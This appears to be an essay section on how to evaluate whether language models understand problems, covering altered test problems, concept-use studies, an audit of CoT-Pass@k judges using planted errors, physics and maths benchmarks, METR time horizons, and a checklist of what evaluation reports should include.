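*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. Researchers studying language models have tended to look hard for passes like the first student's and seldom for failures like the second's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. A model that can't reply in the format a test requires may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

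Extra attempts help a system that understands a problem but makes careless mistakes, and they also help one that guesses. Reading the wrong answers can help distinguish the two. If a system succeeds in 5% of its attempts and most of its wrong answers use the right method but contain an arithmetic slip, it probably understands the problem. If the wrong answers use many unrelated methods, its occasional success looks much more like luck.

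### Altered problems

How to test for understanding depends partly on how understanding is defined. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some people look for competent behaviour, others for the right kind of internal organisation, and others for a connection between words and the physical world. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model understands. Most available tests measure behaviour, but they require more than a right answer.

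One approach is to change a familiar problem so that the familiar answer is wrong. Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. The answer is 100, not 89. GPT-4 did better than chance on problems of this kind but far worse than on ordinary addition.

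GPT-4's drop in accuracy from base-ten to base-nine addition needs to be compared with people's, since most people who understand addition would also make more mistakes in base nine. The drop shows that GPT-4 relied partly on its familiarity with base ten, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had no grasp of carrying.

Researchers can also change the wording without changing the problem. In another experiment that Ananya describes, models judged whether one sentence followed from another, then judged again after researchers rephrased the second sentence but kept its meaning. On sentences from outside their training data, the models changed as many as 58% of their judgments. This other half of Harding and Sharadin's test is easy to forget, because a model that changes its answer every time will do well on the first half.

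Both experiments used models that are now old. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics. Many of the contributing physicists changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem adapts a published calculation from a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas, which give the wrong answer in four dimensions. GPT-6 Astra solved this problem and 48 others.

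GPT-6 Astra can't have succeeded by copying from the paper, because the copied formulas are wrong. It had to work out which parts of the calculation depended on the number of dimensions. That is good evidence of some understanding of the calculation, though Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend known results by known techniques. *PHYRD* (2026) has one set of tasks on deriving published results and a separate set of altered problems, on what happens under modified theoretical conditions.

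### Stating a concept and using it

Asking for an explanation is the most natural test of understanding, but it is probably also the easiest to pass without understanding the concept, because a model can learn to reproduce explanations from textbooks. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that could explain a concept could also use it, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

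Exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone might think that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, and a handful of questions is enough to rule out such mistakes. If a language model can misunderstand haiku in ways that no person would, the same questions may fail to catch it.

Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise, produce or edit examples of the concepts. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed at producing and editing examples 40% of the time each. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when recognising examples (a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where coin flipping scores 1).

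In a further test, each model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. This kind of inconsistency therefore isn't a fixed feature of language models.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of concepts is incoherent in a way no person's would be. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. This looks more human than they suggest, since people can also know what a sonnet is, write a bad one and see that it is bad. Language models read text in chunks rather than letters or sounds, so rhyming may be hard for them to carry out, as holding a toy is for an infant. The failures in game theory are harder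 to excuse this way.

Generate-and-select would also work well in the rhyme example. A model that can recognise its own bad line can discard it and write another. Its success rate would be poor on the first attempt and good within a few attempts, and both figures would be accurate.

The models in this study are from the time of GPT-4o, so its percentages are out of date, but the PotARCin results on ARC puzzles show that the gap it measured persists in models from this year. Assessors should ask models to use concepts as well as define them, and count how often a model does both well for the same concept.

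### Counting only well-reasoned successes

A model that understands a solution should also be able to find a mistake in it. Some researchers have tried to build this into pass@k by having a second model read the reasoning behind each correct answer. Wen and colleagues proposed the best-known version, CoT-Pass@k, named after the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt counts as a success only if the answer is right and the second model approves the reasoning.

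CoT-Pass@k uses the usual formula for estimating pass@k, but counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is right and the judge approves the reasoning. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts, 8 give the right answer, and the judge approves the reasoning in 2 of those. The estimate of pass@16 is 91%, but CoT-Pass@16 is 44%. If the judge can tell good reasoning from bad, the difference shows how much of the score came from lucky or badly reasoned answers.

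Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested whether judges can do this in a September 2026 audit, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and planted errors in copies. In one copy they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning. In another they changed only the final answer. In a third they replaced the right answer everywhere it appeared with the same wrong number, so that the reasoning seemed to support the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each of three judges approved.

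| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number in the reasoning changed | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Answer changed throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's approval rate, so approval was no evidence that the error was absent. In a separate set of copies, removing the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points.

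R1-distill, the judge that Wen and colleagues used, approved most wrong answers, whether the wrong number appeared only at the end or throughout the solution. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they approved more of them when the wrong number appeared throughout. Those solutions contain more mistakes, so a judge that was following the mathematics should have approved fewer of them. These two judges seem to have been checking mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

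With 64 attempts per problem, the gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k averaged 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 points for newer ones. The newer models may well reason better, but the smaller gap doesn't establish this, because the judge missed planted errors in the audit. The gap also shrinks when models produce more correct solutions per problem, since a problem keeps its full score if the judge approves even one of them, and newer models often produce dozens in 64 attempts.

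Some of the planted errors may have been too mild. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps used the number they had changed, and a reasonable reader might forgive an error in a side remark. This objection doesn't apply to the solutions with a wrong answer throughout. More importantly, none of the three judges was among the strongest models available, so a better judge might make the metric useful.

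Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a metric first publish how its judge responds to planted errors. They also recommend reporting the judged score beside plain pass@k, at more than one limit on the model's output length. Neither takes much compute. In testing, the judges produced about a sixth as much output as the main judge had produced for the comparison of older and newer models.

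### How current evaluations handle attempts and help

First Proof, a set of research problems for AI systems, bars any mathematical input or prodding from people. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported on the first batch, ten lemmas that 11 mathematicians released in February. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked of work done with such help, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

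The organisers' own trials produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two were correct. OpenAI used newer internal models and "expert feedback" from mathematicians, and thought six of its ten solutions were probably right. The figures can't be compared, because the models and the amount of help both differed.

Banning hints doesn't by itself limit the number of attempts or determine who chooses which one to submit. The instructions in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a physics evaluation, go beyond such a ban by forbidding agents to ask for guidance, search the web, use outside agents or look at earlier submissions, and by numbering every attempt.

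Assessments without human help best show what an AI system itself contributes, but most users will help the system. Chandra and colleagues expect that feedback from a physicist would substantially raise the accuracy of even their weakest agents. Results with and without help are both worth having, as long as each is labeled.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports how long a task a model can complete. foxphilip explains the method in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%, which is called the model's time horizon. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research and development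 were also getting harder to measure.

The choice of 50% makes a large difference. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14 and a half hours for 50% success and just over one hour for 80%. The longer figure may be more useful to someone who can check the work and try again. Someone who needs five tasks in a row done correctly would succeed about 3% of the time with tasks at the 50% horizon and about 33% of the time at the 80% horizon. Neither figure measures how long a model can work reliably, though people often read the 50% figure that way.

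METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Reporting only a single time horizon would leave out this failure.

*TheoPhysEval* is a good model for reporting this kind of test. Each agent attempted the full set of problems once, without hints, and most problems had an eight-hour limit. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, which were numbers too specific to guess. They also published the cost, which was $116 for GPT-6 Astra on all 50 problems with web access.

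Like the long attempts at Erdős conjectures, an eight-hour run can involve a lot of generate-and-select that the final answer doesn't show. But the agents got no feedback on whether an answer was right. They had to decide which result to submit, so a correct answer is evidence about their ability to select answers as well as generate them. In this respect it is better evidence than a proof that an agent resubmitted to Lean until it passed.

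The single run is the main weakness, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. A score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%, and one run can't show whether the agent would solve the same 49 problems again. Failures can also be linked. GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it, and the difference came largely from one sign error near the start of a connected set of problems.

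Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the answers were right and that the experts' solutions in the answer key contained subtle errors. An assessor who counts every disagreement with the key as a failure will underrate a system that is better than the people who wrote the key.

### What to report

Most of what readers need would fit on half a page:

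- The whole system, including the model, its prompts and tools, and anyone who gave it hints or chose among its outputs.
- The number of problems tried and the number of attempts at each, with the failures.
- The first-attempt rate, and pass@k for a k that the intended users could afford. Results for each problem are much more useful than an average.
- How often a second run on the same problem gives the same result.
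- What selected the final answer, and how many planted errors that selector misses.
- The time and money spent, including on runs that led nowhere.
- For a claim about understanding, scores on altered problems and on finding mistakes, next to the original score.
- For an estimate of harm, the results with the best prompts, budget and checks that a determined user could obtain.
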